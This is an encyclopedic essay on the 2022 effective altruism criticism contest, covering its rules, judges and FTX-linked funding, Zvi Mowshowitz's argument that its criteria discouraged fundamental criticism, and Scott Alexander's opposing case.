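# Criticism of the 2022 Effective Altruism Criticism Contest and Zvi Mowshowitz's Response

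## The 2022 contest and its rules

In June 2022, three members of the effective altruism movement offered $100,000 in prizes for good criticism of the movement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the contest's terms would steer entrants towards safe criticism. The dispute is about whether a movement can get the criticism it most needs by paying for it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of organisations that try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Its members work on causes including global poverty, animal welfare and human survival, and they do much of their arguing in public on the EA Forum, a website where readers vote posts up or down. Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He belongs to the rationalist community, a related network of people interested in clear reasoning,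 whose main website is LessWrong. He knew EA well and shared some of its principles but rejected many others.

### Organisers, money and prizes

On 25 March 2022, Lizka Vaintrob, Joshua Teperowski Monrad and Fin Moorhouse posted a pre-announcement of the contest on the Forum, signed as Lizka, Joshua and Fin (2022). Vaintrob was the content specialist at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA community. Teperowski Monrad worked on biosecurity at the grantmaker Effective Giving, and Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They thought the prize pool might reach about $100,000 if there were enough good entries. They said an ideal entry would be critical, important, novel and constructive, and asked readers to point out anything they might be missing.

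Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) published the full rules on 1 June. They now planned to give out the whole $100,000. They had also expanded the March post's list of qualities from four to seven and added an overall question for the judges.

The prize money came through the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The programme gave independent part-time grantmakers budgets to spend at their own discretion, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars (FTX Future Fund, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). It began with 21 grantmakers, on the theory that large funders often miss the best opportunities. Most of the fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. CEA helped with organisation, such as coordinating the judges.

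The organisers offered prizes of $20,000 for winners, $5,000 for runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions, but did not fix the number of prizes at each level. They said they might award a further $100,000 for outstanding work that looked likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in EA. Anyone who referred a winning piece that its author had not entered would receive 5% of the award. Authors who could not afford to take on a large project could ask for money in advance.

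Entries closed on 1 September. Previously published work was eligible only if it dated from 25 March or later, which ruled out nearly everything critics of EA had written up to then. In the comments under *Announcing a contest*, the June post, a reader asked for examples of past writing that would have deserved a prize. Gavin Leech, one of the judges, replied with a list that included the piece that had won the community's award for post of the decade. He described its disagreement with EA as "half-fundamental". Nothing on the list was eligible, because an old criticism could be entered only if somebody wrote it up afresh.

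### What the organisers asked for

Vaintrob and colleagues gave the judges one overall question to ask of each entry: how far had it changed their mind about something important? A judge could change their mind by revising a best guess about whether some claim was true, or just by becoming significantly more or less confident in it. The organisers then gave seven virtues, the entry criteria, which they said they would look out for in judging:

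- Critical: the piece questions some aspect of EA theory or practice, though it may end by agreeing with what it examined.
- Important: the issue matters for the movement's ability to do the most good.
- Constructive: where possible, the author recommends a specific and realistic action or change of belief.
- Legible: the author is open about expertise, confidence and methods, and makes the argument easy to argue with.
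- Aware: the author has looked for existing replies to the argument and mentions or answers them.
- Novel: the argument is new, or the presentation of a familiar one is.
- Focused: the piece deals with a small number of arguments and objects, preferably specific texts, choices or claims.

The organisers qualified most of the seven criteria. They did not expect every winner to do well on all of them, they said it was fine merely to point out that something was going wrong, and they accepted that restating old criticism could be as useful as inventing new criticism. In *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*, a companion guide published the same day, Vaintrob and Moorhouse (2022) called transparent and legible reasoning one of the most important criteria. They wanted constructive entries because, they argued, finding flaws is much easier than finding improvements that work, so critics left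 to themselves drift towards "an unproductive kind of cynicism".

The organisers also suggested seven formats. One was the minimal trust investigation, in which a writer personally works through the case for and against a claim instead of relying on other people's judgement. Another was fact checking, including following a chain of citations back to its source; the companion guide describes tentative claims in EA that come to be accepted as fact as other research builds on them. In an adversarial collaboration, two people who disagree work together to find out exactly where they differ. Writers could also set out their own confusions about EA, or evaluate an EA organisation's track record and its theory of how it achieves its aims. They could take existing criticism and "translate" it for EA readers, or steelman it by restating it in what they took to be its strongest form.

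The remaining format was red teaming, which was also part of the contest's name. A red-teamer looks for the strongest reasonable case against something, whatever their own view of it, and the organisers asked entrants to flag that they were doing this. Part of the organisers' definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which describes a red team as a group whose job is to subject an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". The definition includes assumptions, so it does not limit a red team to details of execution. Within EA, red teaming typically had a somewhat narrower target. The EA Forum's *Red teaming* entry describes a search for errors in views that are popular or prestigious among the movement's members, such as views about the value of particular causes or organisations.

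The rules allowed fundamental criticism, meaning criticism that disputes EA's basic assumptions, such as utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one producing the most wellbeing overall). The organisers mentioned philosophical critiques in their opening lines. They declined to list topics, because any list would leave things out, and pointed entrants to an earlier post by Monrad in which "normative and moral questions" was the first of four categories of criticism. They also told newcomers that broad criticisms were welcome, but added that focused ones drawing on a writer's own expertise "could stand an especially good chance of being entirely novel". Mowshowitz's complaint concerns what the wording encouraged rather than what the rules allowed.

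### The judges

The panel had thirteen members, including the three organisers. Vaintrob, Jessica McCurdy, Nicole Ross and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked at CEA or sat on its board. Moorhouse and a research scholar who went by TJ were at the Future of Humanity Institute. Zachary Robinson was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in EA. Charlotte Siegmann split her time between Longview Philanthropy and the Global Priorities Institute, Monrad was at Effective Giving, and Xuan (Tan Zhi Xuan), a doctoral student at MIT, sat on the board of EA Singapore. The other three had looser formal ties to EA. Leech was a doctoral student who had founded the consultancy Arb Research, Rebecca Kagan was a Harvard law student who had worked at a security think tank at Georgetown, and the third was an independent blogger called Applied Divinity Studies.

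At least two judges would read every entry, and no judge could veto a winner. The organisers promised that criticising an organisation linked to a judge would not count against an entry. They also promised that judges with a conflict of interest would step aside, and that entrants could ask for a particular judge to do so.

Readers raised the make-up of the judging panel almost at once. On 2 June a commenter named QixiSail, who expected the most valuable critiques to come from outside EA, asked whether the organisers had considered judges from outside it. Moorhouse, replying for himself, gave two reasons for choosing insiders. Their presence would show that the big EA institutions had a stake in the exercise, and people who knew particular parts of EA well were best placed to notice which criticisms it was underrating. He also doubted that every judge would strongly identify as an effective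 altruist. The second reason seems good given the guiding question, since a contest that aims to change minds in EA needs some judges from the group it hopes to persuade, but it does less to address the worry that insiders share blind spots.

The next day another commenter asked what percentage of the judges were longtermists (people who prioritise effects on the far future) and predicted that the contest would pay people "for parroting back the status quo". Leech and Applied Divinity Studies replied without giving a percentage. Leech sympathised and said EA should take conflicts of interest more seriously, but thought it better to ask how often the judges had changed their minds in response to various kinds of argument. Applied Divinity Studies mentioned giving money to causes that help people alive now.

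### The organisers' reasons

Vaintrob and colleagues argued that good criticism is undersupplied relative to its value. Checking someone else's facts is slow and brings little recognition, and a careful critique with a narrow conclusion attracts less attention than a sweeping one, so they wanted to pay for this work. They also argued that someone has to create the feedback that charities in general lack. A company that fails to make a profit eventually goes under, but a charity can keep raising money whether or not it achieves anything, because its donors are not the people it serves. They thought EA particularly needed this feedback because so many of its ideas, especially longtermist ones, were new and untested.

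They also worried that as EA grew, its members would stop questioning everything and start deferring to whoever seemed senior. They quoted a talk from that year in which Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of CEA, warned that movements can turn into clubs where people must hold certain beliefs to get funding. MacAskill was one of the four people on the FTX Future Fund's team, so he was close to the source of the prize money.

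The organisers wrote that the contest was not meant to make EA look open-minded "in a performative way". They intended to reward work they found useful, even if it was unlikely to be popular. They welcomed arguments that EA was too cautious or conventional as much as arguments that it was reckless or strange.

The organizers tried to attract outsiders. Entrants needed no affiliation with EA, could stay anonymous and did not have to post on the Forum. Moorhouse added in the comments that the team was advertising the contest in non-EA circles and would contact the author for clarification if a promising argument came in an unfamiliar style. Applied Divinity Studies said more bluntly that an entry "totally illegible to EA people" was unlikely to improve EA.

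The organisers cautioned entrants against criticising the actions or questioning the motives of a specific individual, especially without asking that person first, and urged them to concentrate on ideas and published work. They suggested taking complaints unsuitable for publication to CEA's community health team, which Ross, one of the judges, headed. There are ordinary reasons for such a rule, since public accusations can be unfair and hard to undo, but it also meant that the contest offered little encouragement to people who wanted to criticise the conduct of EA's leading figures.

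### Mowshowitz's reply

Within days of the announcement, Mowshowitz was criticising the contest on Twitter. The replies soon moved from the contest to central ideas in EA. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune made Open Philanthropy one of EA's largest funders, joined in, and Mowshowitz praised his willingness to explain his thinking. On 6 June Mowshowitz published the parts he considered most important as *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022*, keeping his own commentary to a minimum so that it would be even-handed. The participants had argued about whether donors really had plenty of good opportunities, whether to give now or later, and how much a donor would have to know to judge whether a better laptop for someone was worth the money.

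The full-length version followed on 14 July, according to the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) index. Mowshowitz (2022) began *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* by saying that it was good that the contest existed, that the prize money was good, and that he loved the guiding question. He then went through the criteria almost phrase by phrase, reading them as signals that entrants should stay inside EA's framework. He submitted the post to the contest it criticised, and opened a prediction market on whether it would win at least a second prize.

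## Zvi Mowshowitz's case that the rules discouraged fundamental criticism

Mowshowitz thought the contest would attract the wrong kind of criticism. He believed EA very much wanted criticism of its tactics, and mostly wanted criticism of its strategy, "but only within the framework". Such criticism accepts EA's basic assumptions and disputes how people apply them, for instance by arguing that a grantmaker has overestimated how many lives a programme saves. Fundamental criticism disputes the assumptions themselves.

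His argument has four premises:

1. EA rests on a set of assumptions that its members mostly take as given.
2. People reading the contest announcement would get the message that they should leave those assumptions alone.
3. Writers respond to such messages, so the entries would be less important than they could have been.
4. EA could then tell itself that it had asked for important criticism and received it.

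Mowshowitz began by praising the prize money, the guiding question and the possible extra prize for work that changed EA's course. Later in the post, he also approved of the organisers' interest in hearing that EA was not weird enough. He thought the contest was worth running even if it covered only less fundamental criticism, as he believed it did, provided nobody concluded that it had dealt with fundamental criticism too.

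Mowshowitz did not think the organisers were deliberately discouraging anyone. He blamed "a property of the systems that produce such things", which he thought would persist unless someone worked against it. He was not entirely consistent, since near the end of the post he attributed the message to the intent, "at some level", of the people or systems behind the contest. His argument does not depend on intent, because wording can discourage writers even if nobody meant it to.

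### The 21 assumptions

Mowshowitz summarised EA's framework in 21 points. About a third are ethical claims, such as that utilitarianism is correct ("Alternatives are considered at best to be mistakes"), that suffering is centrally important, and that people should not value themselves or their families above others. A few describe a method: measure things, do what works, and count helping two people as twice as good as helping one. Several are about running a movement, such as giving out money through grant applications, recruiting, and protecting EA's reputation. The rest concern how members live and judge one another. Under "Judgment", he wrote that EAs consider failing to live up to the list morally bad and "sort of like murder".

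Mowshowitz endorsed four of the 21 items on the list: doing what works, sensitivity to scale, the view that wiping out all value in the universe is bad, and "grace", which means accepting that nobody can live up to the whole list. He strongly disagreed with thirteen, including utilitarianism. On the other four, including quantification and obligations to the future, he wanted more of each than most people do but less than effective altruists do. He said the rest of the post did not depend on the exact points. His many disagreements suggested to him that the list was badly divided up, and that a shorter one, starting with utilitarianism, might be better.

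Some EAs say the movement has no such doctrine and only asks how to do the most good with the resources available. Mowshowitz answered that the question already assumes "the most good" is a coherent goal, and that in practice EA treats many of the answers as settled.

peterhartree (2022) gave the most detailed challenge to the list in *Some core assumptions of effective altruism, according to me*, a Forum post that redrafts all 21 points. He thought much of the original was between "a bit off" and "clearly inaccurate". He changed the first item to "two-thirds utilitarianism", which treats utilitarianism as useful and underrated but as one moral theory among others. He replaced "totalization", the claim that EA sees no value in anything outside its framework, with "non-totalising", and called the veganism item "wildly off" after asking a couple of people who knew the American communities better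 than he did. He also distinguished a theory of what is valuable from a theory of how to behave, so that someone can believe all lives matter equally from the universe's point of view and still put their own family first in practice. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, commented that this version was closer to what people in EA actually think.

Others thought Mowshowitz's list was mostly accurate. Gaensbauer (2022), in *It's Time to Fix How Effective Altruism Is Perceived*, found the items imprecise but few if any of them false, and credited him with describing how people perceive EA about as accurately as anyone had. One of the contest's judges, technicalities (2022), in *What I learned from the criticism contest*, put the post among the best entries he disagreed with, but was "really impressed" by the list and found only two errors in it. Under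 Mowshowitz's post, one Forum commenter reported some pushback for not being vegan but attributed it to a small fraction of EAs. Another had asked why the Berlin group's page did not list its 2022 unconference, and was told that past ones had given German EAs a reputation for being too hedonistic.

One problem is that the list mixes a moral theory (utilitarianism), an administrative arrangement (grant applications), and a claim about how some people behave (the veganism item). Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the redraft, noted that any such list is imprecise until its author says whether it covers conditions of membership, common beliefs, or the axioms beneath them. peterhartree aimed to describe what the community broadly accepts, and admitted to idealising a bit.

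Even so, his version is also a framework that keeps impartiality, scale sensitivity and a special place for utilitarian reasoning, all of which a fundamental critic could dispute. This seems enough to support the claim that EA has shared assumptions. It is weaker support for the claim that EA treats challenges to them as mistakes, because the redraft also calls for giving other moral theories serious weight and for rewarding people who criticise and improve on the list.

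### Disagreements stated but not defended

One Forum commenter found it "intellectually lazy" of Mowshowitz to disagree strongly with principles such as acting selflessly to do good and not explain why. The commenter could only guess that he might think selflessness a poor psychological strategy for many people, in which case, the commenter said, EA already agreed with him. The commenter added that even open-minded EAs would struggle to change their minds in response to criticism the post never made.

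Byrnes, another commenter, guessed instead that Mowshowitz was defending markets, and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who made the world better by founding Amazon, presumably for selfish reasons. Mowshowitz, who comments on the Forum as Zvi, said this was closer. He thought competition and people's preference for good things close to home were "features rather than bugs", and that his point extended beyond markets. He called the psychological guess the most "paradigm affirming" of the plausible readings, because EA already acknowledges such problems.

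Mowshowitz said he left his disagreements undefended because he would never have finished the post if he had explained them all, and because readers would have argued about them instead of the contest, as they were partly doing already. The second reason is fair, since his subject was how EA asks for criticism. But he also claimed that EA resists arguments against its foundations, and he gave readers little in the post to test that claim with.

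Some of the difficulty on LessWrong came from different uses of the word "utilitarianism". One reader had taken it to mean a total order over lotteries of world states, which means that a person can compare any two gambles over how the world might turn out and that their preferences never run in a circle. The person could still care about anything, such as beauty, honesty or their own children, so the reader was puzzled that anyone would object to utilitarianism. Another reader proposed calling this "VNM utilitarianism", after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem gives the conditions under which preferences over gambles amount to maximising an expected score. This reader thought most people use "utilitarianism" for theories that we should maximise happiness and wellbeing for everyone affected. Mowshowitz's other items make much more sense with that meaning.

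Another LessWrong reader thought the list had missed an assumption, that there is one correct morality on which people would eventually converge.

### What the wording conveyed

Most of the post is a close reading of the criteria. Mowshowitz later said he went into such detail because a shorter post would have taken much longer to write, and because people had asked him to say exactly what was wrong when he made the complaint in a tweet. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this explanation in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*.

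Mowshowitz conceded at the start that a literal reading of the rules would often not support him, but he argued that people do not interpret such words literally. His case therefore relies on his own judgment of their tone.

The organisers said they "want" to reward work according to how far it changed the judges' minds. Mowshowitz took this to imply a "but", followed by the list of seven virtues. He argued that the judges could simply ask themselves whether their minds had changed. Scoring the virtues as well was, in his view, Goodharting, which means rewarding a stand-in for a goal so that people pursue the stand-in instead.

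He illustrated this by comparing two teachers who assign an essay on population ethics. The first demands double spacing, a particular font, one-inch margins and four to five pages, and marks down anyone who doesn't comply. The second asks students to explain and justify their position succinctly, and says this will probably take four or five pages. The first teacher's students learn to satisfy the rules, without the explanation of the essay's purpose that the second teacher gives. Mowshowitz thought the organisers resembled the first teacher, and noted that their FAQ refers to the criteria as "requirements".

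That line is poor evidence for him because it comes from an answer about whether an entry must meet all the criteria, and the answer begins with "No". The organisers also wrote, in *Announcing a contest*, that they included each criterion because it "can help you most effectively change people's minds", which is close to the justification he wanted. In the March version, *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), the matching sentence ended "but we do value them all". So between March and June the organisers moved towards treating the virtues as means of changing minds. But they did not make the promise he asked for, to judge entries only on whether minds had changed. They still said they would look for the virtues in judging, and an entrant could reasonably conclude that entries would get some credit for the virtues themselves.

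His reading of "just" seems weaker. The organisers had said that changing one's mind could mean revising a best guess, or "just" becoming much more or less confident "in this important thing". Mowshowitz took this to mean that shifts in confidence counted for less and that importance had become optional. "Just" could plausibly imply that shifts in confidence counted for less, but little in the sentence suggests that importance was optional, because "this important thing" most naturally refers back to the "something important" in the guiding question.

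His objection to the organisers' use of "critical" was stronger. Most of their description of the term explains that an entry need not disagree with its target, and they said elsewhere that they would happily give prizes to people who checked a text and found it sound. Mowshowitz agreed that such checking is valuable and that paying only for negative verdicts would tempt critics to be unfair. But he would not call the checking criticism, and he thought an entry that changed nobody's views failed the guiding question. The organisers could answer that confirming a text makes people more confident in it, which they had counted as a change of mind. They argued that testing an idea is worthwhile even when it survives, because people can then rely on it more.

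The rules limited "important" to what matters for "our ability to do the most good as a movement". Mowshowitz would have required only that the issues really matter. Some issues matter because they help people avoid harm or do good more cheaply, and he thought others matter for reasons other than doing good. He also did not care whether the good was done through EA, and he wanted to know if people could achieve more outside the movement.

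### Constructive criticism, legibility and awareness

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to "constructive and action-relevant". He could see how the other virtues would help a piece to change minds, but not this one. He called it a common way of preventing criticism, familiar from workplaces where nobody may bring the boss a problem without a solution. Someone who can find a fault may not know how to fix it, so if critics must do both, the fault goes unreported. He also feared that EAs would hold critics responsible for a problem just for pointing it out. And some criticisms include no fix because their conclusion is that EA should stop what it is doing, or "halt and catch fire" in his phrase, an old programmers' joke about an instruction that makes a computer stop working.

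Mowshowitz took the organisers' qualifications of this criterion as a sign that they knew about the danger, and still expected them to penalise entries that offered no new action. This is the least convincing step in his close reading. If even the qualifications count as evidence of the demand, it is hard to see what the organisers could have written to satisfy him. He also approved of their statement that novelty was "great but not always necessary", although it has almost the same structure. The better argument for his view is that entries competed for a limited number of prizes, so the "Bonus points for concrete solutions" offered in the March post would put entries without solutions at a disadvantage.

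He offered replacements for most of the criteria. Three of them show the difference in emphasis:

| Criterion | The organisers' version | Mowshowitz's version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Takes a "critical or questioning stance" towards some aspect of EA, and may find the original broadly correct | "Examines, criticizes and challenges" something important in EA, and must show some way in which minds should change |
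| Constructive (he renamed it "explicit") | Recommends a specific, realistic action or change of belief where possible | States which important beliefs should change and, if possible, what people should do differently, including stopping altogether |
| Aware (he renamed it "balanced") | Looks for existing responses to the argument and mentions or answers them | Looks for any reasons the author might be wrong, and at least notes those with merit |

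Mowshowitz was nervous even about his own version of the "constructive" criterion, and would have deleted it if the judges were going to score it. He complained that writers could meet the "aware" criterion by dealing with existing replies, without looking for good objections nobody had thought of. Those may be the only objections to a new argument.

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the organisers about legibility, and said that almost everyone, himself included, should probably do more of what they asked. But he worried about claims that are hard to make legible, such as those that depend on a lot of background or on experience that is difficult to put into words. A critic with such a claim must drop it, replace it with a tidier one, write at enormous length, or state it obscurely and hope readers understand. When readers assign numbers to considerations, they tend to give the vague ones a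 low number or none. He also expected the question about expertise to deter people without credentials.

He noted that people can often convey such claims in conversation when they can't in writing. Moorhouse had offered to contact authors for clarification, including through a call, and Vaintrob was happy for newcomers to post rough versions and improve them after feedback. Both offers would help with part of the problem, but only for people who had already decided to enter.

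### Whether writers took the hint

Mowshowitz's evidence that the wording would change what people wrote was mainly his own reaction. He did not know how to write about the foundations of his disagreement in a way he felt was permitted, and he assumed most others felt the same. He also said there were things he could not say. He explained in the comments that he meant opinions for which a person can be "cancelled or otherwise severely punished" anywhere on the internet, not that EA would be especially unwelcoming. Contest organisers could do little about that risk.

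Writers also had a financial reason to be cautious. Mowshowitz believed that professing the right beliefs at least helped people get large EA grants. He did not think this was obviously wrong, since a movement with a giant pool of money has to protect it somehow. A later Forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, reports that critics inside EA learned to watch their tone, add needless reassurances and disguise objections as naive questions because they feared being called "non-value-aligned". These reports fit his account, but they concern the general climate in EA, not the wording of the contest announcement.

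The timetable may also have discouraged fundamental criticism. Commenting on the Twitter discussion Zvi published in June, a LessWrong reader argued that criticism written on the judges' schedule was much more likely to share EA's basic assumptions and tinker with details. This argument does not depend on tone, and it seems stronger than several of the points in the close reading. Someone who rejects EA's foundations may have spent years working out why, and the rules excluded older work.

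There is also some direct evidence that the contest changed how people wrote. According to technicalities, who read 170 entries, one side effect was that people presented mere disagreements or incremental improvements as criticism. Writers therefore did respond to what the organisers seemed to want, but this does not show that the criteria made them avoid fundamental questions. Testing that would require showing different announcements to similar writers and comparing their entries, or at least asking people how they understood the announcement. Not everyone read the announcement as Mowshowitz did. The commenter Ardenlk thought the organisers had "handled tricky questions well".

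### The story EA could tell itself

Mowshowitz thought it was harmful to describe a request for superficial criticism as a request for important criticism. EA could then, he argued, award prizes for well-made work that left its framework intact, and everyone could feel good about how open the movement was. He had no objection to paying for narrow criticism. He checked facts fairly often himself, and said he would have been content with a fact-checking contest advertised as one.

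The organisers had denied wanting to look open-minded for show, and nothing in Mowshowitz's post shows that they were insincere. His claim was about the effect of the rules. One LessWrong reader recognised that effect, complaining that EA tends to congratulate itself on being willing to change its mind without asking what that would involve.

EA had changed course before, though. In a comment on the announcement, Leech recalled an early debate between Oxford leftists and staff of 80,000 Hours. He thought the leftists had the weaker case, but that a critic named Mills had identified the two biggest changes in EA practice over the following decade, one of which was more attention to systemic change. "We moved in his direction, despite him", Leech wrote. Another commenter replied that EA had then failed to acknowledge its mistake, which might help explain why people have little incentive to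 offer certain kinds of criticism. Leech agreed, but pointed out that nobody in particular had decided to shift, so nobody was clearly responsible for giving the credit.

What EA organisations did after the contest would show whether it was a performance. In September 2022 an anonymous commenter suggested that the largest organisations report whether they had changed their views, and that authors say whether anyone had addressed their concerns. The commenter feared that the contest might otherwise come to look like "kabuki theater".

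### His confidence and recommendations

Mowshowitz stated how confident he was in his claims, as the organisers had asked entrants to do. He was almost certain how most of the individual phrases had affected him, and almost as confident that together they would make the entries less important. He was less sure, but still fairly confident, that each phrase affected other people the same way. He was highly confident that his core observation was right and that it reflected a broader problem in EA. That confidence seems too high for an argument that relies so heavily on one reader's reactions. He was more modest about his philosophical disagreements with EA, and told readers to be sceptical unless they had reasoned it through for themselves.

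Mowshowitz said he was most likely to change his mind if he learned that he was repeatedly wrong about how people read and interpret such texts. No single detail would have been enough to change it.

He first recommended that the judges ignore the virtues and ask only whether an entry had changed their minds, which they could still do. He wanted EA to keep soliciting criticism, and to ask for the fundamental kind as explicitly as possible. He advised anyone designing a contest, a grant programme or a job to work out what applicants will think it rewards, and to check that this is what they want to reward. He also recommended giving decisions about money to small groups or single people with varied views, because large panels average their members' views into a consensus. He thought EA should keep its foundations open to question, from utilitarianism up, and not treat them as something newcomers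 argue about before moving on. When EA learned something from criticism, he wanted it to act on what it had learned.

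## Whether red teaming and specific criticism can replace fundamental criticism

Mowshowitz thought the formats the organisers suggested had the same fault as the criteria. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* he called minimal trust investigations, fact checking and evaluations of organisations "inherently local", and said EA does such things all the time. He thought red teaming was similar: "You're sizing up the fish but you're not going to notice the water." For example, someone can check every figure in a charity evaluation without asking whether the evaluator is measuring the right thing.

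Mowshowitz also had doubts about the other formats. In an adversarial collaboration, half the work goes into defending the target. A writer who presents a firm disagreement as a confusion is pretending to be confused so that others can save face. He was most bothered that no format seemed to suit a writer's own central disagreement with EA. The steelmanning format came closest, but it was for criticism that already existed. The formats were optional, however.

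### Red teaming

Red teaming is a difficult case for Mowshowitz because the organisers' definition includes challenging assumptions. He had also listed it among the contest's good features.

The organisers defined red teaming using the UK Ministry of Defence handbook's definition of a red team, without the words "an organisation's". The handbook defines red teaming separately, as the independent use of critical thinking techniques to help "the end user" make a better-informed decision or produce something more robust. The ministry took both definitions from its earlier supplement to NATO's terminology.

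The definition of red teaming suggests that a red team works for somebody who already has a purpose. According to the handbook, which cites the Chilcot Inquiry's finding that peaceful alternatives had not run out, red teaming could have helped before the Iraq war. A red team could have advised ministers against going to war at all, not just on how to carry out their plans. But it would probably have done so by asking whether the war served Britain's aims, not whether those aims were right. In the same way, an EA red team could conclude that a whole cause is a mistake without questioning whether people should try to do the most good.

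EA writing on red teaming supports both a narrow and a broad reading of the term. In *Idea: Red-teaming fellowships* (2022), posted four months before the contest opened, Max Räuker and colleagues proposed that participants examine specific arguments, ideas, cause areas or programmes. Training for Good's *Red Teaming Topics*, a list for small teams that spring, has a heading for "Philosophical & intellectual foundations", but the first topic under it is the claim that this could be the most important century ever, which people can dispute while accepting all of EA's values. But the EA Forum entry on red teaming cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "hypothetical apostasy", an exercise in which people write the best case they can against a view they cherish. That view could certainly be utilitarianism.

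So Mowshowitz seems wrong about what red teaming can do, but he may well have been right about how most entrants would use it. The organisers' *Resource for criticisms and red teaming* told them that red teams could be "arbitrarily technical and narrow".

### Steelmanning

Mowshowitz objected that steelmanning brings outside ideas into EA's framework. Somebody in EA who restates a criticism will be tempted to make it more "EA-correct", and may throw out the most important part. Suppose a critic says that donors should respect what poor people ask for, because the lives at stake are theirs. Somebody trying to help might restate this as a suggestion that surveys of recipients would improve EA's cost-effectiveness estimates, which EA could easily use but which isn't what the critic said.

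He admitted that the person restating the argument might instead discover that it rejects one of EA's assumptions and say so plainly. But he worried that readers would then decide the critic needed to study the basics of EA, which had happened to him.

He thought steelmanning extracted a criticism's good points at the expense of conveying what its author meant. The organisers' suggestion to work with an expert from outside EA was a partial safeguard. A reader of their guide proposed adding the Ideological Turing Test, in which people try to state an opposing view so well that its supporters mistake them for fellow supporters. This seems a better way to convey fundamental criticism, because the critics judge whether the restatement is accurate.

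### Scott Alexander's opposing case

In July 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* that people find specific criticism more threatening than fundamental criticism. He had expected someone to write a post like Mowshowitz's, and one appeared while he was editing his essay. Zabel (2022), in *[Linkpost] Criticism of Criticism of Criticism, ACX*, posted the essay on the EA Forum on 4 August with Alexander's permission.

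Alexander began by describing how much EA likes criticism. A careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50 upvotes on the Forum, while a post arguing against development aid based on randomised trials had got 389. He wrote that readers would now expect to hear that EA welcomes only criticism that flatters it and shuts out whatever truly threatens it. People would want to say this whether or not it was true, he argued, so they should be especially careful about believing it.

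This is a good reason to look for evidence, but it does not count against the complaint. People may expect a story because it is usually right. Mowshowitz made this point in a reply that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. He added that most organisations in EA's position are "faking it" when they ask for criticism, but gave no figures for that either.

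Alexander's main evidence came from his own profession, psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting offered many sessions on racism, bias and the field's other failings. He thought that psychiatrists would happily agree that their field was systemically racist and blind to the harms of capitalism. He predicted that they would get annoyed if asked why they prescribed esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine, which is a mixture of esketamine and its mirror-image molecule. He expected the angriest reaction to being asked whether it was ethical to charge poor patients three-digit fees for missed appointments. The question about esketamine implies that the psychiatrist being asked is failing patients and ought to learn about another drug, while the sweeping attack accuses no particular psychiatrist.

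Alexander then compared two criticisms of EA. *Some Blindspots in Rationality and Effective Altruism*, by Remmelt, was his example of paradigmatic criticism, his term for criticism of a field's whole way of thinking. It argued, among other things, that EA treats people as individuals when they are interdependent, and that its members seek an objectivity that doesn't exist. His example of specific criticism was Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants. Sempere argued that the programme was substantially less effective than Open Philanthropy's other programmes, and that the funder had kept it going after this was easy to see.

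Alexander noticed three differences, which Zabel quoted in full:

- He could not have guessed Sempere's conclusion in advance, but he could have guessed Remmelt's.
- He could name people who would gain or lose status from Sempere's review, and none who would from Remmelt's post.
- Sempere's review told people what to do, which was to cancel the programme or, since Open Philanthropy had already done so, to make such decisions sooner. Remmelt's post was harder to act on.

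He concluded from this that the usual claim, that powerful people prefer specific criticism because it challenges them less, was "the exact opposite of the truth".

Two examples are weak support for this, and Alexander said he was probably being unfair to Remmelt. Remmelt replied that some of his claims were vague, but that most of the distinctions were specific, drew on dozens of papers, and had gone through many rounds of feedback. He had felt "quite some tension" about posting them in the community. He also thought Alexander's response on individualism was obviously flawed. That criticism is fair, because Alexander had written that nobody ever says the opposite of "we are all more interconnected than we think", but in the same essay he defended individualism on the grounds that individualist countries seem richer and better to live in.

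Another reply came from an anonymous reviewer who had studied development economics at graduate level and had written a review that prompted the essay. The review covered *The Anti-Politics Machine*, a book about failed development work in Lesotho. The reviewer explained that general criticisms of aid often rest on specific failures that experts know about and other readers do not. Writers leave out the specifics because few people have heard of the World Bank's projects in Lesotho in the 1970s, and supplying all the background would turn a forum post into a technical book of several hundred pages. Alexander agreed with all of this. The reviewer's point weakens his first and third differences, since a criticism can look predictable and hard to act on simply because the reader has not seen the cases behind it.

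### Mercury and the next paradigm

Alexander accepted that fields sometimes need a new paradigm, but doubted that anyone could get one by asking for it. His example was Einstein's theory of gravity replacing Newton's. Newton's theory gave the wrong figure for the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, by about forty arc-seconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century. Alexander thought new theories come from small, well-recorded errors like this one rather than from vague dissatisfaction. If EA needed a new paradigm, he thought it would come from complaints like Sempere's, a hundred of which might reveal some broader failure.

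He also said that people who demand a new paradigm too early can't preach its principles, because nobody knows them yet. Instead, they preach ideas that followers of the old paradigm already approve of but haven't put into practice, usually because the ideas are vague, impossible or not worth doing.

Several commenters objected to the history. Archpawn wrote that Einstein found his theory by asking what was inelegant about the old one, and used the drift in Mercury's orbit to convince other scientists. Chaostician pointed out that astronomers could explain the drift without giving up Newton's theory, by supposing that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. The same kind of reasoning had led them to Neptune. Einstein worked largely from thought experiments, such as what a person chasing a light wave would see. Others said a more important anomaly came from the Michelson-Morley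 experiment, which had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

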